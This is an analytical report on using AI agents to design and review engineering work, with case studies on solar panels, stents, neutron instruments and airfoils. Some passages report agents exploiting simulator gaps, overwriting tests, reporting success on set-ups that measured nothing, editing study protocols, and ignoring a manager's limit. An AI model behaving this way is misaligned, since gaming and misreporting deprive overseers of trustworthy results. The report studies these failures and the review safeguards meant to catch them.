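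Models can also make mistakes when comparing numbers written in different notations. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked several small open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models were right only 50–70% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Yet the researchers could recover the sizes of the numbers from the models' internal activity, with an error of about 2.3% on simple text, so the models had the information but did not use it in their answers.

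Larger models probably do much better on such questions, but there is little reason to rely on them for a comparison that one line of code can make. Code can also give a wrong verdict because of rounding. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a paper on auditing hiring software, points out that a computer may store 0.05 as 0.050000000000000044. A strict rule of "at most 0.05" would then reject a value that meets it exactly, so the rule should include a tiny tolerance. The paper also recommends reporting the value and its uncertainty next to the verdict, because a result just inside a limit is hardly different from one just outside.

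Judges are less consistent when a request is reworded than when it is repeated exactly. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured this difference across 25 judges and 880 items, and found that rewording reduced agreement on all four types of task. The drop was largest when judges had to choose a grade on an ordered scale, at 0.181, where 1 is perfect agreement. The next largest drop was 0.057. This gap is a reason to ask for a yes or no on each requirement instead of a grade out of five.

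The order of the options can also affect the verdict. Mahmud showed the models both modules of a pair and asked which was correct. When the order was reversed, Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice on 20 of 114 pairs, usually favouring whichever module came first.

Pressure from a user is harder to remove, because a reviewing agent is supposed to listen to its manager. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accept a conflicting answer more often when a user raises it as an objection than when they are shown both answers together from the start. They also accepted it more often when the user gave reasons, even wrong ones. A manager who writes "I think this one is fine because the load is mostly static" may therefore get agreement instead of a second opinion. A new review without the manager's comment would be more independent.

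Access to tools doesn't fully protect a reviewer from suggestion. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checking whether an agent had moved a database correctly confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and scored the work 0.99. A second judge also received a false note from a supposed expert who had screened the work. It confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the work 0.70 and failed the run.

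### Why the errors go in different directions

The studies disagree on whether false alarms or missed errors are more common. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers and tested 12 reviewing systems. Most systems raised few false alarms but missed many errors.

| Study | What the models reviewed | Flaws missed | False alarms |
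|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmud | Short chip modules | 0–3.5% for 11 of 12 models | 2–59% of sound modules |
| Somasekharan and colleagues | Images of simulated flows | 2 of 16 | 4 of 4 sound cases |
| *Beyond Consensus* | Feedback on students' programs | Over 75% | Under 4% of valid items |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Scientific papers | 19–98% | Under 10% for most systems |

The choice of model explains part of the difference. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 points in how many errors they found.

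The task matters at least as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted only one of 114 flawed chip modules, but it found just 12% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when given a single sentence asking for a referee report. With detailed instructions on what to check, it found 37%. In the chip task it had to answer a direct question about a short module, while as a referee it had to read about 13 pages with no hint that anything was wrong.

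Prompts can also bias a reviewer toward rejection or acceptance. Mahmud's prompt included the warning "Do not assume that syntactically valid code is functionally correct", which probably encouraged some of the false rejections. Examples in a prompt can make a reviewer more lenient. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge of answers to questions about videos received sample verdicts to imitate. When most of the samples were acceptances, its acceptance rate rose 20–30 points above that of human judges. An equal surplus of rejections caused no comparable drop. A company that builds its prompt from past approvals could unintentionally produce a lenient reviewer.

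The evidence a reviewer sees probably also affects its verdicts. Each fault planted for CFD Forge was one bad value among many healthy ones, and the model judging alone mostly relied on its overall impression of a finished run. A chip reviewer, by contrast, sees only the code and can nearly always find something in it to object to.

Even within one task, the direction of error can depend on the criterion. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), language models assessed the quality of engineering requirements. They never wrongly flagged requirements as incorrect or inappropriate, but they often flagged valid ones for poor conformance.

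Error rates from one setup are therefore a poor guide to another. A company has to test its reviewer with the prompt, evidence and kinds of design it will use in practice. To show with 95% confidence that the reviewer accepts fewer than 3% of flawed designs, the company would have to test it on about 100 flawed designs and find that it accepted none.

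## Designs that pass the rule without being sound

Testing a reviewer on 100 flawed designs shows how well it catches ordinary mistakes. An agent that creates designs poses a harder problem, because it keeps revising a design until the score is high. If the rule or the simulator has a gap, designs that exploit it score well, and the agent keeps and builds on them.

### Why a search finds the gaps

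Suppose 100 candidate brackets all have a true peak stress of 130 megapascals, slightly above the limit of 125, and each simulation has a random error of about 2%. Each bracket then has about a 3% chance of a simulated stress below 125. But the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is 94%, and the search will pick that one.

Simulation errors often depend on the shape. A coarse mesh smooths out the stress peak at a sharp inner corner, so the simulation underestimates the stress most in brackets with the sharpest corners. An agent that tries to lower the computed stress may therefore come to favour the shapes that the simulator models least accurately.

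In *NeutronGym*, Ding and Do (2026) measured a mild version of this effect. They built an environment in which language models design instruments that guide beams of neutrons, and a simulator scores the designs by tracing random samples of neutrons. When they used three new sets of random numbers to rescore 230 passing designs from a trained model, 80% passed every time and 5% failed all three.

The agent doesn't need to intend any of this. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour. In one, a program that learned a boat-racing game by trial and error circled a lagoon, hitting targets that kept reappearing. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

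An unsound bracket can pass because the rule omits a requirement, such as room for a spanner to reach the bolts. The repair is to add that requirement. A bracket can also pass because the simulator is wrong for its shape, as with the sharp corners, which calls for a better simulator or a narrower range of shapes. Or the agent can change the task, for instance by reducing the load from 40 kg to 30 kg, in which case the repair is to use files that the agent can't edit.

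### Solar panels that float

Brenner, Dorfman and Platt ran into the first two problems in the project they describe in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026). They wanted a fixed arrangement of solar panels that collects more energy than a flat panel on the same roof. A language model repeatedly rewrote a short program that places triangular panels inside a box. A simulator then scored each design by the energy it would collect in Boston on 21 June, tracing rays from each panel towards the sun at six-minute intervals through the day.

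The first search found designs that collected about four times as much energy as a flat panel. Their upper tiers floated unsupported in mid-air, which let light pass underneath to other panels. The optics may well have been right, since panels hovering there would let light through, but the score didn't require the structure to stand.

The fix was a connectivity check. The code starts from the panels that touch the ground, then repeatedly adds every panel that shares a corner with one it has already reached. If any panels cannot be reached this way, the design gets a heavy penalty.

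The next search again produced high-scoring designs, this time with stacked, overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide. Where the gaps between panels were tiny, the simulator did not detect the solid surfaces, so light passed through them and several panels could collect the same light. This was an error in the simulated physics that no real structure could reproduce. Some designs also had panels outside the permitted box, which avoided shadows. Brenner and colleagues added penalties for overlap and enforced the box.

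They describe the whole process as a cycle:

1. The language model searches for high-scoring structures.
2. The simulator scores them.
3. A coding agent and a human expert inspect the results for violations of physics.
4. The coding agent patches the simulator or adds a constraint.
5. The search starts again.

The table compares the scores before and after the repairs. Brenner and colleagues give no score for the overlapping slivers.

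| Structure | Panel area allowed, relative to the base | Energy relative to a flat panel |
|---|---|---|
| Floating tiers, before repairs | Unclear | About 4 |
| Open cube, designed by people in 2012 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Best design after repairs | 3 | 1.99 |
| Best design after repairs | 5 | 2.30 |
| Best design after repairs | 20 | 2.29 |

The drop from 4 to 2.3 isn't an exact measure of the exploit, because the first search may have had a different limit on panel area. Still, most of the apparent advantage over the human design disappeared. With the same amount of material, the best repaired design beats the open cube by 2.9%.

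Even that gain needs checking, because the connectivity check accepts a large panel that touches its neighbour at a single corner, and the score doesn't account for weight or wind. The score also covers only direct sunlight on one day. In the design with the largest area, the east–west partitions tilt by 19°, which is the angle between the noon sun and the vertical in Boston on 21 June. In late December that angle is about 66°. Brenner and colleagues chose a single day for illustration, but a manager who wanted power all year would need a different score.

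### A stent that improves, but by how much?

A stent is a small mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent to redesign. A balloon expands this stent inside the vessel. The expansion strains the bends in the metal, called crowns, and magnesium tolerates little strain. The agent could change about 1,650 values in the stent's geometry and run up to 15 simulations, each taking about two hours.

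The score was the 90th percentile of the strain across the stent's 60 crowns. The agent lowered it by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085. The redesigned stent also had to open as wide as the original, shorten no more and use no more metal, within small tolerances. Rebuilding and remeshing the same design changed the score by at most 0.003, so the improvement is much larger than the noise.

Starostina and colleagues defined the score and set the limits and tolerances before the first call to the model, so nobody could loosen them after seeing the results. A design that failed to build or run used up one of the simulations and could never count as valid.

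As another precaution, the limit on how much the stent may shorten was set in millimetres instead of as a percentage. If a longer stent shortens by the same number of millimetres, it shortens by a smaller percentage, so a design could meet a percentage limit just by being longer. The choice was prompted by three earlier trial calls in which the language model proposed a first change to the design. Two of the three proposals made the stent longer.

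The two-hour model leaves out crimping, in which a machine compresses the stent onto the balloon before a surgeon inserts it. An earlier design by the same agent had cut the original score by about 25%, but in an independent model that includes crimping and damage, the reduction was 14%. The design was still an improvement, because the most damaged spot had 63% less damage at full expansion. However, crimping took about 16% more force, and the tips of facing crowns touched. The design also spread the strain out, so more of the metal exceeded the damage threshold (8.6% against 7.0%). No one has reported a test of the final 32% design in the independent model.

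Conventional optimisers also exploit gaps in their targets. Starostina and colleagues ran Tosca, an industrial program that reshapes a part to lower its stress, on the original stent. Tosca's own target fell by 39%, but strain built up in patches next to the links and supports, which the target didn't cover. Strain there reached about 2.7 times the highest value in the material data. The simulation holds stress constant above that value, so the extra strain didn't raise the calculated stress.

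On a simpler part, a plate with a hole, Tosca's best design had a peak stress of 95.5 megapascals on its own coarse mesh and 109.4 on a finer one. Tosca had created a sharp step that the coarse mesh couldn't resolve. The coarse mesh also understated the peak stress in the language models' designs, by 4–10%.

### Why a person still writes the set-up

In the stent study, people wrote the simulation set-up and the agent could change only the design. Starostina and colleagues instead had six language models write the whole study, including the simulation files, the script that reads the results, the score and the limits. The test case was a bar with a known best shape.

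Five of the six models produced a study that measured the right thing in most of their sessions. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, did so in one of nine. In five sessions its starting design never ran, though three of those took place before the researchers fixed a problem with how error messages reached the models. In the remaining three, Qwen accepted a set-up that ran but measured the wrong thing, and reported success. These set-ups used a material that couldn't deform permanently, or recorded zero pulling force or no strain. If the recorded force is always zero, every bar meets the requirement to resist at least as much as the original.

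Three of the four set-ups that Qwen got running were wrong. The warning that weaker models accept bad set-ups is based mainly on Qwen. GPT-6 Astra got the set-up right in its only session, but one success is too little evidence to hand over the job, especially since a wrong set-up corrupts every verdict that follows.

### When the agent changes the task

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes the crudest version of this problem in software, citing earlier work in which trained models overwrote the tests for their code, deleted checks or replaced the scoring function.

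An agent can also change the rules because it thinks they are wrong. In one of Starostina and colleagues' smaller experiments, a second copy of Qwen 3.5 reviewed the plan and wrongly objected to the formula for the metal's volume. The designing agent believed the objection, edited the study's protocol and carried on outside the official study. The researchers excluded that session from their comparison.

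AI CFD Scientist, the fluid-simulation system from Somasekharan and colleagues, explicitly bans its agents from inventing a different experiment, swapping the variable under study or relaxing the success criteria to make a failing case easier to run. The ban is necessary because, when a check rejects a run, one of the agents revises the written requirement before the next attempt. That agent may legitimately change a numerical setting to stop a crash, but it could also avoid the problem by asking for an easier flow.

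Somasekharan and colleagues don't report a test of whether the agents obey their instructions. The faults they planted tested only the image-based check, and they leave a person to judge whether a repair has changed the experiment. A direct test would give the system requests that can't succeed as written, then compare each original request with what finally ran.

The published runs give mixed evidence. In two studies the system declined to draw a conclusion from unreliable measurements, which is what the ban is meant to encourage. But in one of those studies it also departed from the user's request to run four turbulence models, including a Reynolds-stress model, on the same mesh. It replaced the Reynolds-stress model with a second version of a simpler model, and the four meshes ranged from about 27,000 to 38,000 cells. In another study, the request called for values of a coefficient around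 6, but the results list values from 0.15 to 0.45.

Somasekharan and colleagues don't explain these differences. The turbulence model changed at the planning stage, so the agent may not have been rescuing a failed run, and some of the mismatches could be errors in the write-up. Either way, a manager gets results for a different problem from the one in the request. A ban in a prompt is also weaker than CFD Forge's arrangement, where the agent can't edit the limits.

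### Is it enough to patch each exploit?

The case for patching is fairly strong. Each patch works in every later search, and after a few rounds the solar designs looked buildable. Engineers improve their own checks in much the same way after a failure. It would also be impractical to list every requirement of a solar roof in advance, including that it must not hover.

But patching only removes exploits that somebody notices. An exploit worth 3% is harder to notice than a fourfold gain from floating panels, because it looks like good engineering. The final solar design beats the cube by about 3%, and Brenner and colleagues do not report recalculating the result with finer cells or a second simulator. They also used the same coding agent to look for exploits and to write the patches, so any exploit that both the agent and the human expert overlooked would remain.

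Patching one gap can also lead the search to another. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that earned points for damaging enemies in the video game StarCraft II. Some enemies had shields that recharged, so the agents let them recover and attacked again instead of finishing them off. After the researchers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the game's simulator.

Ding and Do found nine flaws in their own scoring and tasks. In one task, the agent had to maximise the neutrons that a sample scatters onto a detector, while a block called a beamstop shielded the detector from the direct beam. Wide openings let the direct beam leak around the beamstop, and the detector counted this leak as signal. The leak made the pattern on the detector narrower, so an upper limit on the pattern's width couldn't catch it, and Ding and Do added a lower limit.

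The leak turned up again in automatically generated versions of the task. Opening everything as wide as possible passed 8 of 25 cases, one of them with 11,992 times the target signal. Of the 35 best designs the researchers had stored from their own searches, 22 were leaks. They finally added a geometry check that rejects any design that gives the direct beam a path to the detector.

On another repaired task, training raised a small model's pass rate from 18.0% to 98.7%. The researchers then found that a rule that used no model and copied two limits from the task description had a pass rate of 96.3%. They now test every task against such shortcuts before using it, but they acknowledge that the tests are incomplete "by construction".

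Some checks can catch exploits that nobody has thought of. Mirrors and lenses can't concentrate a neutron beam beyond a certain density, so Ding and Do calculate the most neutrons that could reach the detector and reject any design that exceeds this by more than 10%. A similar limit on sunlight could expose solar panel designs that are credited with the same light more than once. But these limits catch only large exploits. A scattering detector normally receives far less than the maximum, so even a sizeable leak could stay under the limit.

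Recalculating the winning design in an independent model is a more general test, because a design that exploits one simulator's errors is unlikely to gain as much in another. It also takes much longer. The fuller stent model took 39 hours for the agent's design, compared with about two hours for the model that guided the search. At that speed a company can check a few finalists, but the faster model's results still determine which designs become finalists.

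## What human approval adds, and when it becomes a formality

After the finalists are recalculated, someone must still decide which design goes forward. In the airfoil study, the manager made this decision and twice overruled the reviewing agent.

### Two overruled verdicts

The reviewing agent had marked both designs valid. One was a NACA 9512, with 9% camber and a lift-to-drag ratio of 206. The manager asked for "standard camber of between 1-6%" and a better pitching moment, which is the section's tendency to tip its nose up or down. The agents responded with a NACA 5412, whose ratio was only 101. The original request was for the highest possible ratio, but the manager didn't mention the drop and asked instead for a lift coefficient close to 0.7, up from 0.582.

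The agent had read the numbers correctly. Both designs met every numerical limit in force at the time, and the manager then changed the limits. People often find out what they want by seeing what they asked for, and no reviewing agent could have guessed a preference for ordinary camber from a request for the highest ratio. In early design work, revising the requirements after seeing the results may be the most useful thing a human reviewer does.

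The agents handled the second request badly. The reviewing agent suggested a camber of either 6% or 7%. The designing agent then listed its limits, gave the camber range as 0% to 9%, and chose 7%. That range came from the original requirements, and the manager's 6% limit was missing from the list.

Kumar and Karniadakis don't name the final section, but they report that its camber exceeds 6% and its lift coefficient is about 0.808. If it is the 7% section, two extra points of camber added 0.226 to the lift coefficient, or 0.113 each. A section with 6% camber would then have had a lift coefficient of

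0.582 + 0.113 = 0.695.

A single section could probably have met both requests. The 7% section broke the camber limit and missed the lift target by 0.108, nearly as much as the rejected 5% section (0.118). More camber in the same place also strengthens the nose-down pitching that the manager wanted to improve.

Kumar and Karniadakis acknowledge in a caption that the final section breaks the 6% limit. They attribute this to "competing requirements", but judging by their numbers, the camber and lift requests don't seem to have competed. In the published exchange, no agent asks the manager to waive the limit. The manager may have known the section broke the limit when accepting it, but the study doesn't print the last round of review, so we can't tell. If the system doesn't add a manager's correction to the requirements, though, the manager has to remember it and recheck it in every later round.

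In the two published replies, the manager supplied preferences that the agents lacked but didn't mention the critical Mach number that was missing from the evidence.

### An engineer who was another agent

Two interventions are too few to show what a reviewer usually contributes. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports a count of 134 reviews. Its system builds finite-element models in Abaqus, a commercial program. The system's agents write a problem specification and then a modelling plan, and an engineer must approve both. While building the model, the system asks the engineer for help when it is stuck or faces an important decision.

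Lei and colleagues tested the agents on six benchmark problems, running each three times. In 16 of the 18 runs, the answer was within 10% of the published value. The engineer approved the work at 79.9% of the review points and made 27 corrections, all about engineering intent, such as the direction of a load or the shape that a drawing implied. The agents debugged the software themselves.

Some problems needed many more corrections than others. A tapered beam bending under its own weight needed none in three runs, while an L-shaped bracket that buckles sideways needed three or four in every run. All three bracket runs passed. The corrections probably helped, but Lei and colleagues did no runs without a reviewer, so nobody knows how many would have failed without one.

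In these runs, an AI agent called the "proxy engineer" took the place of a human engineer. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 that built the simulations. A supervising agent, also running on Opus 4.8, checked each of the proxy's decisions before passing it on. Lei and colleagues give sensible reasons for using a proxy. A human expert might know the published answers and steer the system towards them, and couldn't review the same problem three times without being influenced by the earlier reviews. The proxy never saw the answers and started each review with no memory of earlier ones.

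That makes the benchmark cleaner, but it removes most of what makes human approval unreliable. The proxy has no deadline, and it doesn't get tired by the hundredth review or grow used to the system being right. The 27 corrections are therefore decent evidence of which questions such a system leaves open, but they reveal little about how well a working engineer would answer them. Lei and colleagues say they still have to validate the arrangement with practising engineers.

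The proxy does not get tired, but in one run it still missed a serious error. The reported stress had almost exactly the right size but the wrong sign, which normally means that tension was reported as compression or the reverse. The system's automatic checks also missed the error.

### Why the approval rate says so little

Lei and colleagues write that roughly four in five consultations "confirmed" the system's work. An approval confirms something only if the reviewer would have objected to bad work, and the approval rate can't show that. With the letters used earlier for the error rates, it is

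approval rate = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a,

where s is the sound fraction, and r and a are the false rejection and false acceptance rates. One measured number can't determine three unknowns. The four imaginary reviewers below all approve about 80% of what they see.

| Reviewer | Sound work | False acceptance | False rejection | Flawed share of approved work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
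| Too strict | 95% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Misses half the flaws | 60% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Approves four in five at random | 60% | 80% | 20% | 40% |

The last reviewer is rubber-stamping, which means approving results without examining them closely enough to notice an error. Occasional rejections make this reviewer's record look like an attentive reviewer's. Telling these reviewers apart requires an independent check of whether each item was sound. Lei and colleagues checked the final answers of the 18 runs this way, but not the work at each of the 134 review points.

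### A trial at an aerospace manufacturer

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues tested their agent, DUCTILE, with only two practising engineers at GKN Aerospace. The engine maker had sent new loads for the structure at the back of a jet engine's turbine because a neighbouring part had changed. The task was to turn those loads into input files for the structural analysis.

The researchers built four realistic surprises into the delivery. The file was in a new format and the attachment points had new names, both of which would make an ordinary script fail visibly. The other two would have caused silent errors. The loads were in imperial units, so a script that read pounds as newtons would make every force about 4.4 times too small. The engine maker had also sent a separate instruction to multiply all forces in one direction by 1.04, and a script without that correction would produce files that looked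 normal.

A specialist at the company set the acceptance criteria. The agent had to identify all four changes and produce the correct load files and values.

The two engineers supervised the agent very differently. The first, who had worked with agents before, asked for a plan, approved its seven steps, let the agent finish, and then inspected the script and the output files. The second, who was new to agents, asked for one small step at a time, starting with a single load case, and checked each result before continuing. Both ended up with identical, correct files.

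Pradas-Gómez and colleagues also had the agent do a longer version of the job on its own, including the structural simulation. It was right in all ten runs, and the specialist checked the logs and results by hand. The researchers then told it to stop if the inputs didn't match the company's written procedure, and it stopped correctly in ten out of ten runs.

Ten successes in ten runs rule out only success rates below about 74%, at 95% confidence. An agent with a true success rate of 74% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row (0.74¹⁰). Pradas-Gómez and colleagues report that ruling out rates below 90% takes 29 straight successes, and ruling out rates below 99% takes 299. They recommend at least ten runs before a company uses an agent for real work, and more if the task is critical.

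The perfect score also applies only to the final version. During development, agents fetched the wrong document, ran into contradictory company documents, and made things up. The researchers fixed the set-up and switched to larger models until these failures stopped, ending with Claude Opus 4.6.

They distinguish dexterity from judgement. The agent takes over the dexterity, which means knowing the file formats and operating the tools. The engineer still has to judge whether the method is appropriate and whether the results make physical sense and satisfy the certification requirements.

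The trial didn't test that judgement much, because the agent made no mistakes in either session for the engineers to catch. Both engineers said its actions were easy to follow, which is a good sign, but an engineer can follow a log and still not notice that a factor of 1.04 is missing. A language model that also judged the results agreed with the specialist every time, but the specialist had passed every run, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed just as often.

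While developing the system, the researchers noticed that they were tempted to accept the agent's output, and that they read its conclusion before examining how the agent reached it. The temptation grew when a second agent had already approved the work. An ordinary user would probably feel it at least as strongly, because the researchers had spent months finding out how the system fails.

### Automation bias

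The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. As an example, it cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, described in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025).

The participants were online workers in the United States. Each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure presented as an AI's suggestion, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. They scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

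Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions overall, so it accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 68% with this requirement and 66% without it.

Many engineering reviews make it easier to approve a design than to reject it. A reviewer can approve a bracket with one click, but rejecting it means writing an explanation and waiting for another simulation.

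People with a favourable view of AI also missed more errors than sceptics did. This result is a correlation, because the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random. Fewer than half of the participants had filled in the attitude survey. Participants did about equally well whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect, and offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference.

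The type of error mattered far more than any of this.

| Error in the suggestion | Share that participants caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

People missed most of the errors they could find only by applying a definition, even though the definitions were printed at the bottom of every screen. Dangerous errors in engineering are often of this kind. For example, a stress of 110 megapascals can be typed correctly but be unreliable because the mesh was too coarse.

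Every participant in the experiment saw suggestions labelled as coming from AI, so the results can't show how well people would have done alone or with suggestions from a colleague. The experiment shows what leads reviewers to make more or fewer corrections, but it doesn't measure how far the AI misled them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, defines automation bias more strictly. Participants first made an estimate without help, and the researchers counted automation bias only where someone had been right and then gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice from the AI. None of the engineering studies above recorded the reviewer's own opinion first, so automation bias can't be calculated this way for them.

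### Fatigue and habit

Participants in Beck and colleagues' study reviewed ten tables. An engineer who works with agents every day may face far more requests, and attention tends to fade.

The clearest complaints that approval becomes a formality come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. The study concludes that a long run of approvals may reflect habit or deadlines rather than growing trust.

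*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically, sometimes because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give users enough information to make a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the file does. A manager asked to approve "design 14, all checks passed" also has too little information to decide sensibly.

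People answering these prompts mostly judge whether an action is safe, which is a narrower question than whether a design is sound. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* claims that automated checks matched or outperformed human approval in the company's tests. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result. Even if it is right, the tests compared software with people clicking through prompts, not with engineers examining a design.

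Code review is a closer parallel, because the reviewer reads finished work and decides whether the project should accept it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code, made by 400 repeat reviewers over about seven months. It splits each reviewer's record into an early and a late half.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 30.1% | 36.8% |
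| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median wait for a review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The comment figures compare the first and last tenths of the reviewers' experience, and the other rows compare the two halves. The wait includes the time before anyone opens the code, so its increase probably reflects a growing backlog.

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations for the rise in approvals. The reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents deserved more trust. They may have been overloaded and approved doubtful cases as a result. Or they may have begun to check less carefully after many good experiences. Yu and colleagues favour the last, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most.

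That argument is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to say than one who wants corrections. Comments would fall as approvals rose even if reviewers read just as closely as before. Better code would produce the same pattern, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly.

There is some evidence that better agents don't fully explain the rise in approval. Approval rose with a reviewer's own experience, and the calendar date made little difference. If the agents had improved, newcomers late in the year should have approved more too. But a team may also learn over time which jobs to give an agent, which would raise the quality of the code that an experienced reviewer sees. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with everybody.

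Even in the last tenth of their experience, these reviewers approved only 42% of the time. The study is a good reason to watch for fading attention, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from carelessness.

### How far this applies to expert engineers

Online workers checking emissions tables have little at stake and no training in the subject, so they probably make more errors than engineers would. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) examined this difference across 13 studies. Nine found automation bias. In the four that didn't, specialists did tasks that fitted their jobs, and the studies that did find bias in similar conditions had much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no reason to review the AI's recommendations properly.

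Licensed engineers have a reason to check work before approving it. In North Carolina, an engineer who certifies work must be in "responsible charge" of it. According to training slides from NCDOT (2026), the state's transport department, this means directly controlling the work, examining it throughout its development and being able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. The state's licensing board confirmed in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) that the engineer remains fully responsible however much of the work an AI did.

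Asking the approver questions about the work is a useful way to tell whether the approval was a formality. The engineer who took DUCTILE through the job one load case at a time could probably explain where each number came from, while someone who had read only the agent's closing summary could not, even if the summary was right.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experts relied too much on AI, especially just outside their own field, such as experienced programmers working in an unfamiliar language. Engineering agents make it common for people to review work outside their field. When one system handles the aerodynamics, structure and noise of a drone wing, the person who approves the result is unlikely to be an expert in all three.

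Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision needs. They draw on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, even though the operator must still step in when the work is hardest. They also warn that when reviewers disagree with an agent less and less often, they may be giving in even though the agent's work has not improved. Their position paper collects other people's findings, mostly from outside engineering, and contains no new measurements. The step-by-step engineer at GKN learned the task while supervising it, which is a small counterexample from one person in one session.

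Workload may matter more than any of these differences between people. Each MarkovSim run produced about seven review requests. An engineer given 20 such runs a day would have about 150 reviews, which would take more than 12 hours at five minutes each. An engineer who had to finish by evening would approve many of them without checking them properly, regardless of skill or licence.

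## Checks that keep the manager in control

Better procedures can settle some questions in advance, send fewer designs to a person and show whether the reviews work. Telling managers to be more careful won't help much if they don't have time for all their reviews. Most of the safeguards below come from older engineering practice or from research on other kinds of automation, and few have been tested directly with design agents.

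### Criteria fixed before the run

A manager who sees the result first can adjust the limit to fit it, and so can an agent with permission to edit the criteria. Writing the criteria down before the run makes any later change visible. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) requires projects to record acceptance criteria for verification, validation, uncertainty and sensitivity. For the wall bracket, with its limit of 125 megapascals, they might be:

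- Verification: the estimated mesh error in the peak stress is below 3%.
- Validation: the predicted sag is within 10% of the sag measured on a test bracket.
- Uncertainty: the stress is still below 125 megapascals after adding its estimated uncertainty.
- Sensitivity: the stress is still below 125 megapascals if the load is 10% higher.

The last criterion can change the verdict. In a simple analysis, stress rises in proportion to the load, so a bracket at 121 megapascals would reach 133 and fail, while one at 110 would reach 121 and pass.

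The main drawback of fixing criteria early is that it takes expertise, as acceptance contracts do. In early design work, the manager also needs to be able to change a criterion. When that happens, code should recheck every design in the review, including those already accepted. The CFD Forge experiments compared ways of applying criteria and didn't vary when people wrote them, so they don't measure the benefit of fixing criteria early.

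### One requirements record

In the airfoil study, the designing agent exceeded the manager's camber limit while working from an older list of requirements. Having every agent read a single, versioned list at the start of each round would address this. An entry might read: "Requirement 4, version 2. Camber 1–6%. Set by the manager after round one. Replaces 0–9%, proposed by the reviewing agent." Code could then compare the design's 7% camber with the 6% limit and stop the design. Each verdict should also include the version number of the requirement applied.

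The software is cheap, but the manager has to keep turning comments into requirements or confirming an agent's wording. For example, "a better pitching moment" can't go into the record until someone chooses a number. A shared record also spreads its own errors. If it gives the wrong weight for the air-conditioning unit, every agent will use the wrong load, so their agreement won't show that the load is correct. None of the studies described so far compares a system with and without such a record.

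### Recorded waivers

A manager may have a good reason to accept a section with 7% camber when the limit is 6%. NASA calls such an exception a waiver, an official authorisation that releases a project from a requirement. The waiver record should give the requirement, how far the design misses it, the reason for the exception and the name of the person who approved it. Agents should be able to request a waiver but never to grant one.

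NASA also requires anyone reporting simulation results to a decision maker to warn explicitly about any waivers and unmet acceptance criteria, and to give at least a rough estimate of their effect. The manager who approves the design therefore learns about any waiver an engineer granted.

A waiver takes a few minutes to write, and having to give a reason might have prompted someone in the airfoil study to try 6% camber first. But people can grant waivers as carelessly as they approve designs. If managers keep waiving the same requirement, either the requirement is wrong or they have stopped taking it seriously, and someone should find out which. Waivers are an established practice in aerospace, but their effect on agent-run reviews is untested.

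### An inconclusive verdict that goes to a person

When evidence is missing, the reviewing agent can return an "inconclusive" verdict instead of guessing as the airfoil reviewer did, and it should say what is missing. If that is a number a program can compute, such as the critical Mach number, the system can run the calculation itself. The manager should get only the cases that need a human decision, such as how much change between meshes is acceptable.

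NASA follows a similar principle in reporting. If nobody has estimated the uncertainty in a result, the report must state that clearly.

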